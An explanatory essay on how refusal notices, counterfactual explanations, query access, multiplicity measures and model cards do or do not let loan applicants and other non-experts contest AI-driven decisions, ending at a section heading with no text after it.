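# What documentation lets non-experts contest an AI model

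## What does it mean to contest a model, and who does it?

Contesting an AI model means challenging the model, or a decision based on it, on grounds that someone with the power to change it must answer. Banks, welfare agencies, schools and employers use models to score people and decide what they get, and a few large developers sell general-purpose models to almost everyone. Developers and public bodies publish or file documents about these systems, partly so that outsiders can hold these organizations to account. Most of those outsiders have no training in machine learning. They include the applicants and claimants whom a model scores, the caseworkers who act on the score, and the advisers, judges, councillors and journalists who examine it later. The term "non-expert overseer" covers all of them.

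### A refused loan

In an invented case, a woman applies to an American bank for a car loan. The bank's scoring system gives her too few points, so the bank refuses her and cites "insufficient credit history" as the reason. She has had the same credit card for nine years and thinks the bank has made a mistake.

Her letter is ordinary. "Insufficient credit experience" is among the four reasons in *Sample Form C-3* (2022), a template from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US financial regulator. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, a lender must give its principal reasons, and these must be factors that its system actually scored. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

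She can get a free copy of her file from the credit bureau if she asks within 60 days, dispute any errors in it, and see her credit score. If the bureau has lost the card from her file, she will find out. But if the file is right, she cannot find out whether the bank's system read the nine years correctly, how many points a credit history is worth, how far short she fell, or whether the bank lent to other people with one card and nine years. Even the stated reason depends partly on how the bank chooses it. The commentary lets the bank compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed or with the average for all applicants, and the two methods can produce different main reasons for the same refusal.

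*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a judgment about a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the company behind the check must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The company may be able to do this by explaining how much the result would have changed with different data, but handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

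### Understanding, recourse and contesting

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) starts with a loan applicant and argues that a person can have a perfect explanation of a decision and still be unable to contest it. The bank chooses what to include in its explanation, but an applicant who suspects the bank is wrong needs to choose what to ask.

Suppose instead that the bank advises the applicant to open a second account, keep it for two years and apply again. This is recourse, meaning advice on what a person could change to get a better decision next time. It may be good advice, but it assumes the present refusal is correct, whereas contesting questions the refusal itself. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) starts from this contrast in its account of when a decision should be overturned. *Counterfactual Explanations and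 the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) adds that recourse concerns a future decision and assumes that the bank and the applicant are cooperating, while contesting concerns a past decision, and the bank may prefer that she never finds the error. Advice is useful only if it concerns things she can change, such as her savings, but a challenge will often depend on things she cannot change, such as her age or race, because the bank should not be counting them. A letter written to give good advice will therefore tend to leave out what she needs for a complaint.

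Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they require only the weaker kind. That seems right for her. She has to show a serious possibility of error, and the bank can then check its records.

In 2019 Australia proposed voluntary AI ethics principles, one of which was that people affected by an algorithm should have an efficient process for challenging its use or output. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published responses that touched on this idea. Some respondents treated contesting as a principle in its own right, even a democratic one, while others saw it as a means to fairness or accountability. Lyons and colleagues point out that if contesting is only a means to transparency, an organisation can publish an explanation and claim to have met the principle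 without offering an appeal.

Respondents largely agreed that the purpose of contesting a model was to protect individuals, and most pictured this happening through familiar routes: internal review, ombudsmen and courts. Many wanted people to be able to challenge a system's design, training data and effects on groups as well as its output. They said little about what an explanation would need to contain for such challenges to work. Most of the responses came from universities and companies, so the people most exposed to such systems had little part in them.

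### What people challenge, and what power they have

The loan applicant could make three quite different complaints. She could claim that the bank got her own case wrong. She could claim that it wrongly refuses a whole group of people, say those with a single card. Or she could dispute the bank's general statement that its system predicts repayment accurately and treats applicants fairly. A challenge can thus aim at one decision, at a pattern across many decisions, or at a developer's or deployer's claim that the system works or is safe. (The developer, or provider, builds the system; the deployer, here the bank, uses it.)

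Huang and Grote would use the word "contest" only for individual decisions. They treat whether to use the model at all as a question of justification, which takes statistical skill to answer. In their view, experts should test and audit the model, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so properly. This is reasonable, since nobody can judge an error rate from one refusal letter, but it leaves the public with no way to respond when the assurance is false.

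In the Australian scheme now known as robo-debt, individual appeals helped the people who won them but did not change the system. For four years, the government matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically sent people demands for money. It pressed them to prove that they owed nothing, although the law put the burden of proof on the government. Many people did not contest their notices. Lyons and colleagues recount that some appealed to a tribunal and won on grounds that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action.

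Experts on European regulation expect much the same. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 of them, partly about a French algorithm that flags welfare claimants for possible fraud. The experts thought that individual challenges mainly serve individual interests and that collective action is more likely to change a system. But they also thought that ways to take collective action were barely explored in EU law.

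*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traces 43 real disputes over AI systems. The researchers chose well-documented, mostly high-profile cases, so the set is a better guide to what can happen than to what usually happens.

The main overseer of a single decision is the decision subject, the person it is about. She can complain, appeal or sue, and if she wins, she gets her money or benefit back. A caseworker who has the final say can sometimes correct a bad score before it does harm. But having the final say also exposes the caseworker to blame, which organisations use to protect the system. After a false face-recognition match in Detroit led to a heavily pregnant woman being accused, the police chief blamed "poor investigative work" rather than the software.

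Most individuals can't spot patterns because they see only one case each, but intermediaries such as welfare advisers, charities, unions and lawyers see many. In the disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, such groups coordinated similar complaints, brought class actions, went to regulators and ran press campaigns. Unlike advisers, judges can order an organisation to hand over evidence or stop a practice, but only after someone brings a case.

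Journalists, elected representatives, employees and regulators contest general claims that a system works, and their main power is often to make such claims hard to defend. In 2020 Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, called the algorithm that graded school-leavers' exams "robust" and "dependable". Students protested, and the government withdrew the grades that year. It could use teachers' own assessments instead, and Pi and colleagues think this mattered as much as the publicity. Elected representatives may hold the relevant papers but be unable to use them. In one American dispute over a data centre, the company's non-disclosure agreements stopped them from sharing details with residents. Regulators can fine companies, but Clearview AI, an American face-recognition firm, has largely avoided paying its European fines by arguing that it is outside the regulators' jurisdiction.

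With a general-purpose model, there is often no refusal letter or right of appeal, only a developer's statement that the model is safe enough to release. Pi and colleagues include one broad challenge of this type, the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It was highly visible but achieved little or nothing, which they attribute to the harms not having happened yet and to a demand that ran against the whole industry's commercial direction.

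### The documents

Five types of document recur in these disputes and in the rules meant to prevent them. A model card is a short standard document on a model's intended use, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report on a deployed AI system, and the term now usually means a frontier developer's account of its own safety tests. Under the EU AI Act, technical documentation is the file that the provider of a high-risk system must keep, and an annex to the Act lists what it must contain. These three documents describe a system as a whole and would not tell the loan applicant anything about her own application.

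An individual explanation does concern one person's case. The bank's letter is an example, though it gives little detail. A freedom-of-information (FOI) request is a legal request for records that a public body holds, so it would not help against a private bank. It does let the reader decide what to ask for, which is rare among these documents. Pi and colleagues mention a proposal that campaigners coordinate such requests to gather evidence for later challenges.

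### Where a challenge fails

Stewart names five points at which a challenge can break down. Each assumes that the challenger has got past the one before.

| Point of failure | In the loan case | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | The bank refuses her without explanation | A duty to explain |
| A reason without evidence | She reads "insufficient credit history" and cannot check it | Access to evidence |
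| Evidence without a forum | She can show the error, but the bank hears no appeals | A compulsory route of appeal |
| A forum without standards | A reviewer hears her and may decide however he likes | Published standards and past rulings |
| Standards without a remedy | The bank admits the error and leaves the refusal in place | A duty to correct |

Stewart thinks most law and research focuses on the problem of missing explanations. In his collection of 168 legal cases, however, success was associated with access to evidence but not with the quality of the explanation.

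Documents can directly supply only the missing reason and the missing evidence, because these are information. An appeals body needs staff and a duty to hear people, and a remedy needs someone with the power to order it, so even an excellent model card can't provide either. Published standards are also documents, but the body that hears the appeal has to adopt and follow them.

People can also lose the legal standard they would rely on, even when they still have evidence and a court to hear it. In a rule effective 21 July 2026, the CFPB takes the position that the federal law against credit discrimination does not cover disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but fall harder on a protected group, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article from the consumer-law organisation NCLC. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate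 Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree. Disparate-impact liability also survives in housing law and in many states, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. Still, if a group of applicants proved such a pattern at the bank, federal credit law might now give it no weight.

Documentation can supply only part of the missing evidence. Stewart finds that evidence helped people verify that the organisation had handled their data correctly, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test the system by changing the inputs and watching the result. Records can support verification and comparison, but a document can at most report tests that somebody else chose to run. To run their own tests, people need query access, which lets them submit altered inputs to the model.

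### A test for documents

This suggests judging any document about a model by whether it lets readers state a specific claim, check it, and put it to someone who must answer. Nobody has to answer a claim as vague as "The system is unfair," but a reviewer with the records could settle "The bank's system counted my nine-year-old account as new" in minutes.

A document that raises its reader's trust in a system without giving them any ability to contest it offers reassurance. The bank's page may be accurate when it calls the system "rigorously tested", but a bank with a bad system could print the same page, and the applicant could not tell from it whether the system was good. Appeals can reassure in the same way. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation cited by Lyons and colleagues, governments have pointed to the existence of an appeals process as a reason to resist reform.

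The refusal letter passes the test for errors in the credit bureau's file. The applicant can name the mistake, check it against her own statements, and dispute it with the bureau. She can do none of this if the bank's model is wrong. The letter gives her the bank's address for questions, but it offers a formal dispute only with the bureau, which, in the wording of the CFPB template, "played no part in our decision".

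## What evidence would justify overturning a model's decision?

If the credit bureau has lost the applicant's card, it can correct its file, but the bank's refusal stands until someone persuades the bank to reverse it. To do that, she needs evidence that the refusal was wrong. The bank may have misjudged whether she would repay, it may have misread what her record implies, or its model may be wrong about people much like her even if it is right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues formally define each of these errors, which makes it possible to work out how much a given disclosure could prove.

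### From a person to a decision

The framework starts with whether the applicant would repay, which nobody can observe when the bank decides. The variable y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. If the bank wants to lend only to people who repay, Freiesleben and colleagues call its decision normatively correct when it matches y. The norm is the bank's own aim, whether or not that aim is a good one.

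The bank cannot see y, so it relies on features, which are recorded facts about her such as her income. Among all people with exactly her features, x, the share who would repay is p(x). The bank lends when p(x) is above a threshold, τ, that it chooses. Unless τ requires certainty, the bank will lend to some people who default, and a strict τ will also make it refuse many who would have repaid. A decision that correctly compares p(x) with τ is epistemically correct, meaning that it is correct given what anyone could learn from her features.

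But the bank does not know p(x) either. It estimates p(x) with a model, p̂, trained on past customers, and it gives the model the data it has stored about her, x̃, which may contain mistakes.

| Step | Notation | The applicant's case (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | y | Whether she would repay, which nobody knows |
| Probability given her correct features | p(x) | Also unknown |
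| Accepted threshold | τ | The bank lends above 80% |
| Actual decision | p̂(x̃) compared with τ | The model gives 74%, so the bank refuses |

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the true outcome, which here means that the bank refused her but she would have repaid. It is epistemically contestable if it differs from the decision that follows from p(x) and the threshold, which here means that p(x) is really above 80%. A decision can be contestable in one sense but not the other. If p(x) is 90%, refusing her is an epistemic error even if she would have lost her job and defaulted. If p(x) is 70%, the refusal is epistemically correct, but it is normatively contestable for the seven in ten people with her features who would have repaid.

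Both definitions rely on the bank's own standards, so the customer cannot use them to argue that 80% is too strict or that the bank should not consider her neighbourhood. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out such ethical objections, including discrimination. They reason that most disputes never reach a court and that a bank negotiating with a customer should accept an argument based on its own rules.

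### Why explanations only show an error nearby

Some researchers hope that people will catch a model's mistakes by comparing explanations of its individual predictions with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three of the many methods for producing such explanations. They argue that even if the common-sense rule is correct, an explanation that conflicts with it is not enough to show that the model made a mistake.

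A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Using a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, they trained a decision tree, a model made of branching yes-or-no questions. It refused one applicant who had asked for 1,344 and would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Two applications that similar ought to get the same answer, so the model must be wrong about one of them. But it may have been right to refuse at 1,344 and wrong to accept at 1,382, and then correcting the error would do the applicant no good. (The researchers let this tree overfit its training data. It was right 68% of the time, when approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time. The example shows what can happen and says little about how often real lenders' models do this.)

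LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights indicate which features push the estimate up or down for applicants similar to her. For the same German applicant, LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money makes someone a safer borrower. If common sense is right that it doesn't, some of the model's probabilities for similar applicants are wrong. This is weaker than what the counterfactual showed, because a wrong probability can still lead to a correct decision. For example, if the threshold is 80%, a model that estimates 95% when the true probability is 85% still decides correctly.

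Anchors, the third method, looks for conditions under which the model makes the same decision for nearly all similar cases. In the German data, one anchor combined a certain current-account status with a loan of more than 31.5 months, and the model refused all 83 training applicants who met both conditions. A common-sense rule might be that people with long loans and good savings should be accepted. By that rule, the model wrongly refused the ten training applicants who fit both the anchor and the rule, but the person who asked for the explanation may not be one of them. If she were, and the bank accepted the rule, she would not need Anchors, because her refusal would already contradict the rule.

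Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "somewhere contestable" if the model decides at least one case similar to the person's wrongly, and a model "somewhere inaccurate" if it gives an inaccurate probability for at least one such case. Almost every model makes both kinds of error, so a bank can admit to them and still stand by its refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can give stronger grounds for overturning a decision.

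### A wrong figure in the file

Suppose the bank recorded the applicant's monthly income as $2,400 because someone swapped two digits, and her payslips show $4,200. With the correct figure, the same model gives 83%, which is above the threshold.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a bank's model is correct, and an applicant's true features would reverse its decision, then the refusal is epistemically contestable. The bank can hardly dispute that the model is correct while using it to refuse people.

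To make this case, she needs the bank to disclose the values it stored about her and the result of rerunning the model with her correct income. Her payslips alone would prove only that there was a mistake. If the corrected income had produced 78%, the refusal would stand despite the mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to have "what-if" access, a limited form of query access.

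A counterfactual explanation would be a poor substitute for the list. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank refuses her because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She would discover the error from a counterfactual only if it mentioned that ratio and a cut-off she knew she already met. Asking her to check the record is easier and would also catch errors in any other field.

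### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose the file was right and the 74% stands. The bank could still have built many other models. Its developers chose the type of model and its settings, some for good reasons, some by convention and some arbitrarily, as with the random number that starts the training. Different choices would have produced models that are just as accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which is called predictive multiplicity. Researchers call a group of comparably good models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

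Suppose the bank trains 200 such models, and 130 put her below 80% while 70 put her above it. The smaller group is 35% of the total. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) calls this share the conflict ratio. It is zero when all the models agree and 50% when they split evenly.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if her data are correct, the ratio estimates a minimum for how often models built this way are wrong about someone with her features. Of the 200 models, 130 are wrong if the right decision is to lend to her and 70 are wrong if it is to refuse her, so at least 35% are wrong either way.

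Here she needs to be told the conflict ratio for her own case. She cannot work it out from the bank's overall accuracy, and querying the bank's one model would not help, because she would also need to see the other models' outputs.

### Evidence the model never saw

The last ground applies even if the bank's data and probability are correct. The applicant has paid her rent on time for nine years, but the bank's model has no input for rent. If taking her rent record into account would raise her probability above 80%, the record is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. They compare this to a professor who accuses a student of cheating and then looks at the student's drafts and version history.

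This argument rests on the principle of total evidence, which says that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. A supporting theorem says that decisions based on more features make no more mistakes on average, provided both models are ideal. As stated, the theorem counts all mistakes equally, and it can fail when the threshold is not 50%. For example, a group of applicants may all look 81% likely to repay until new evidence splits them evenly into 79% and 83%. A bank with an 80% threshold now refuses the first half, most of whom would have repaid, and its share of mistaken decisions rises from 19% to 48%. The theorem does hold if a bad loan counts as four times as serious as a wrongly refused good one, as an 80% threshold implies. The principle therefore still holds, but a bank that looks at more evidence may wrongly refuse more people.

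*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that a decision-maker should not presume that a data-driven rule suits the person in question, and should require more certainty and more individual information as the possible harm grows.

To use this ground, the applicant needs a list of the features the model uses and a way to submit what is missing. The bank has no model that includes rent, so nobody can calculate her new probability. She has to argue for how much the rent should count, and a person at the bank has to use judgment. Freiesleben and colleagues think the bank should be most willing to listen where its model predicts poorly or its prediction for her is uncertain, so a high conflict ratio would strengthen her request. They rank overruling evidence as the strongest ground because it comes closest to the true outcome, but somebody without a lawyer would probably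 find it easier to win by pointing out a wrong figure in the file.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote agree that a single counterfactual chosen by the bank will rarely give a person what she needs. But they set a lower bar for the evidence, which only has to trigger a review, and they also consider discrimination, so they find counterfactuals more useful.

One real case that Freiesleben and colleagues discuss is that of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was behind a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. His case depended on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. It also depended on his illness having caused the bad score and having little bearing on the work, neither of which an explanation of the model could show. The counterfactual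 "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might need no such support. Freiesleben and colleagues' definitions do not cover this complaint, because a model could use race and still predict accurately. They accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, and a disclosure rule would need to cover both errors in prediction and ethical objections.

In an invented case, a hospital's model predicts that a man named Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to be low in iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, which gives him too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. His diagnosis is overruling evidence in Freiesleben and colleagues' sense. The counterfactual does not prove the model wrong, but it shows him which assumption to challenge.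 This seems to be the best use of such explanations, though Yaojun also has to know a fair amount about anemia.

Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision. An applicant might have got the job with a better test score, another year's experience, or a different skin colour, and the employer would rather mention the experience. Testing suspicious features one at a time can miss their combined effect, because changing an applicant's race or sex alone might make no difference, while changing both gets her the interview. But the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of features. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with a case worker to help choose them.

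Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank and an applicant who would repay the loan both want the right decision, and leave adversarial settings to future work. Huang and Grote trust the bank less, which is the safer assumption when deciding what a bank must disclose.

### A right to question the model

Stewart sets out a detailed procedure for such questioning, which he calls counterfactual interrogation and wants to be available before anyone files a lawsuit. If an algorithm played a material part in a decision against someone, she would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and would get a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank for each, but no code or training data. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the decision. If it had not kept that version,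 the presumption would be in her favour.

The alterations should be ones that ought not to matter, such as a different name or another format for the address. She would have grounds for appeal if such a change

- took her across the threshold,
- moved her rank by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than 5 if she was already close to the threshold, or
- belonged to a set of at least three changes that fitted a known pattern of discrimination.

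The organisation would then have to justify the difference. Stewart presents the numbers as starting points for regulators to adjust. The 15-point limit relies on informal tests of how much scores vary by chance.

Stewart's example is Maria, an invented 58-year-old engineer whose job application scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Moving her graduation from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Replacing the older technologies on her CV with newer ones gives 0.69, and changing "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" gives 0.58. The name is the only detail that plainly should not matter, and changing it leaves her below the threshold. An employer could reply that knowing newer software is a real qualification, and that a later graduation date changes how much experience she appears to have. Stewart concedes that people will often disagree about which changes should be irrelevant, and he leaves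 that question to whoever hears the appeal.

In the loan case, the applicant could use one query to test the corrected income and others to test whether her sex or address affects the result. She could not use queries to learn the conflict ratio or to test her rent record, which the model does not take as an input. Query access is therefore powerful for contesting a wrong figure or a suspect feature, but she would need other disclosures for the conflict ratio and the rent record.

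Stewart's legal cases offer some indirect support, though they don't test interrogation itself. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. He warns that people with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. His coding may add to the effect, because in borderline cases he recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and people who can do that already have a better case.

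### Gaming, copying, privacy and cost

One worry about query access is that people will use it to learn which false answers to give. Stewart points out that American civil-rights groups have tested landlords with matched pairs of applicants since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. The comparison is limited because those testers do not receive scores. Still, a bank can ask for payslips, so an applicant who learns that a higher income would help her gains little by inventing one. In fraud detection, however, a cheat could use queries to learn how to avoid detection, so Stewart would give access in such fields only to licensed representatives. Huang and Grote worry that people who are already well off will be best at adjusting to what they learn.

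Organisations can cheat too. A bank could recognise test queries and answer them more fairly than real applications, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced checks with unusual inputs.

A rival might also use the answers to copy the model. Stewart replies that 50 queries would cover less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical system, far too few to reconstruct how it combines them. That is plausible for a complicated model, but much less so for a simple scorecard that adds up points, since changing one input at a time would show exactly how many points each is worth. Stewart also proposes limiting each person to ten queries a month across all their applications, so using all 50 would take five months.

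Letting an applicant query a bank's model can also put other people's privacy at risk. Huang and Grote note that someone with enough answers may be able to infer sensitive information from them. The known protections work only if queries are limited, but each query the bank refuses could leave the applicant with a suspicion she cannot check. Privacy is a weak objection to showing her the bank's own record of her or letting her send in her rent receipts.

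Stewart estimates that a testing interface would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of deploying a system. He bases this on the existing process for disputing credit reports. Americans file about eight million disputes a year, equal to 4% of consumers who use credit, and each costs $5 to $10 to handle. The estimate relies on an analogy, and the case workers whom Huang and Grote want would cost more.

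The conflict ratio requires many extra models, but Frohnapfel and colleagues found that a few hundred can be enough. They used data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, because another team's algorithm can list every comparably good model of one simple type for that data. There were more than two million, and for 52% of people, at least one model's prediction differed from the rest. With only 500 models, the researchers found such conflicts for 48%. The extra models have to be varied, though. In other tests, much of the disagreement went undetected when every model was trained on the same data, so a bank could get a flattering ratio by never varying its training data.

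A bank could also object to which models were counted. In one of these experiments, on predicting who has a job, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) restricts the idea to "good models" that developers would be likely to deploy, and a bank could fairly say that it would never have deployed one ten points less accurate.

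Freiesleben and colleagues answer the cost objection more bluntly. They argue that the right to contest is nearly meaningless without this evidence, and that an organisation that cannot afford to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

### Does disagreement prove an error?

The applicant's conflict ratio of 35% describes the bank's way of building models, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusing her was the right decision, then the bank's model and the 129 others that refused her were right, and the models that approved her were wrong. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) distinguishes multiplicity, which is whether a prediction could have been different under an equally valid model, from whether the prediction is correct. Across a whole population, disagreement does track error, and independently trained models disagree with each other about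 as often as they are wrong. But this does not show which individual decisions are wrong.

Agreement among the models doesn't prove that a decision is right, either. If the bank gives all 200 models the wrong income, they may all reject her application. Frohnapfel and colleagues add that a ratio of zero may only mean that the models were too alike.

She would benefit from knowing how much the models' estimates differ. They might all lie between 76% and 84%, in which case her application would be a close one that her features cannot settle. Or they might range from 30% to 95%, which would suggest that the bank's data contain little information about people like her, and that she should send in any other information she has. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) lists this range among the available measures and treats disagreement among good models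 as a possible sign of a fundamentally difficult case.

How common arbitrary predictions are seems to depend on the system and on how one counts them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) classed about 20% of predictions on the COMPAS data as arbitrary for one popular type of model. Singh and Castillo's *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found less disagreement among 78 similarly accurate models built as alternatives to a risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. Any two models agreed about 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of prisoners. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo also required every model to meet conditions on fairness and common sense, which may have made the models more alike.

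Singh and Castillo propose to give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal", because prisoners get the benefit of a successful objection without having to make one. Compared with the original single models, the rule cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%. It also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%, although the tool now in use misses 84%. Singh and Castillo defend the rule for punitive decisions, where the law already gives people the benefit of the doubt. It would be harder to defend for loans, because a bad loan can also hurt the borrower, and a bank that lent whenever one model in 200 approved would in effect have given up its 80% threshold.

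*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) instead adjusts the models so that they disagree less, which loses some accuracy. The applicant would then get a more consistent answer, but it could still be wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues list multiplicity as one of the grounds that can justify reversing a decision. For a loan, it seems to justify only a new review by a person who will consider further evidence. Frohnapfel and colleagues similarly recommend that deployers not leave high-conflict cases to the model alone. If a loan officer had already made the final decision, the ratio would be even weaker evidence, since the officer might have refused the applicant whichever score they saw. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that earlier research had generally not tested whether disagreements between models affect the decisions people make with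 them.

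## Can lay readers use model cards to find fault?

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a model card, one or two pages of standard information, with each model they release. Researchers had found biases in commercial systems, but only after companies had put them into use and the people affected had complained. For example, after commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, she and others showed that such systems made disproportionately many mistakes about darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues expected developers, buyers and policymakers to read the cards, along with "impacted individuals", who could use a card "to pursue remedies".

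### What each field lets a reader dispute

The card has nine fields.

| Field | What the developer should state | What a lay reader could dispute with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, address for questions | The deployer runs an outdated version |
| Intended use | Intended tasks and users, and uses that are out of scope | The deployer uses the model for something its developer ruled out |
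| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Nobody tested the model on people or conditions like the reader's |
| Metrics | Measures of error, decision thresholds, uncertainty | The developer gave priority to the wrong kind of mistake |
| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing them | The people in the test differ from the people the model now scores |
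| Training data | The same details if possible, or at least the mix of groups | The developer taught the model a bad definition |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | The model makes more mistakes about one group |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | Very little, since developers mostly describe intentions here |
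| Caveats and recommendations | Known gaps and further tests needed | The deployer ignored a gap that the developer had admitted |

The statement of intended use is probably the most useful part of a model card for a lay reader, because she only has to compare it with what the deployer does. Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a model that scores online comments for toxicity lists helping human moderators as an intended use, and rules out fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. If a newspaper deleted her comments based on the model's score alone, she could quote the card to the newspaper. But she would first have to find out that the newspaper used this model and that no person checked the score. Developers can also define the intended use as broadly as they like, and a broad definition rules out few uses.

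Some technical fields contain choices that a reader can dispute without knowing statistics. People who run a surveillance system want it to miss few suspects, while the people it watches want few false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers explain which kind of error they gave priority to and why, and a councillor could dispute the explanation. In the toxicity model's training data, a comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. A reader might object that this definition covers much legitimate political argument.

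Results by group could support a claim that a model performs worse for some groups. The toxicity card shows that the model's first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already noticed. Mitchell and colleagues also want results for combinations of groups, because of cases like that of Emma DeGraffenreid, who joined a failed lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But a breakdown by race and sex together would have shown that the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men.

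These results are easy to misread, though. The other sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, reports four error rates. Of the older men whom the model labelled as smiling, an unusually large share were not smiling. Among men in general, the model missed an unusually large share of real smiles. Someone who confused these two error rates would make a complaint that the developer could easily rebut. Even someone who read the card correctly would learn only how the model did on the developer's own test, so the loan applicant would still need the bank's results for people like her.

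The smile card also discloses that the tests covered age and gender but not race or skin type. A reader could use this to demand the missing tests, but not to show that the model is wrong. None of the nine fields explains how to challenge a decision.

### What developers leave out

Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity, and that standards were unlikely to prevent misleading cards in the near future. They recommended using cards alongside other checks, such as outside audits and adversarial testing by technical and non-technical people.

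Many developers leave the critical fields empty. *RiskRAG* (2025), by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, analysed 450,000 cards on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, as they stood in July 2024. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those contained text copied from a set of 2,672 cards. A reader of a copied risk section learns nothing about the particular model. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 cards on the same site. According to Rao and colleagues, 17% of those had a section on risks and limitations, as did 39% of the 100 most downloaded.

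Popular models seem to have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models. In a broader sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90% described architecture and test metrics, but only about 60% listed out-of-scope uses, one of the most useful entries for a lay reader. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) found that developers covered technical matters fairly well but often omitted how to report incidents and how uncertain the results were.

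*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten model cards against 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines and documentation templates. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face. None of the ten explained how to contest harmful behaviour by the model or get redress, and only one directly gave contact details for the developers. Eight of the 26 guidelines called for a procedure for contesting, but the original model card template does not include one. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers may see cards mainly as marketing.

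Even a full card is weak evidence that a model performs well. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the documentation of 500 models with their measured performance and found only a weak link. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what independent users got. A lay reader cannot detect such a gap from the card.

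These audits cover only models that developers chose to share publicly, so they include no figures for the scoring systems that banks and welfare agencies run. People affected by those systems may never see a model card.

### How non-experts read a card

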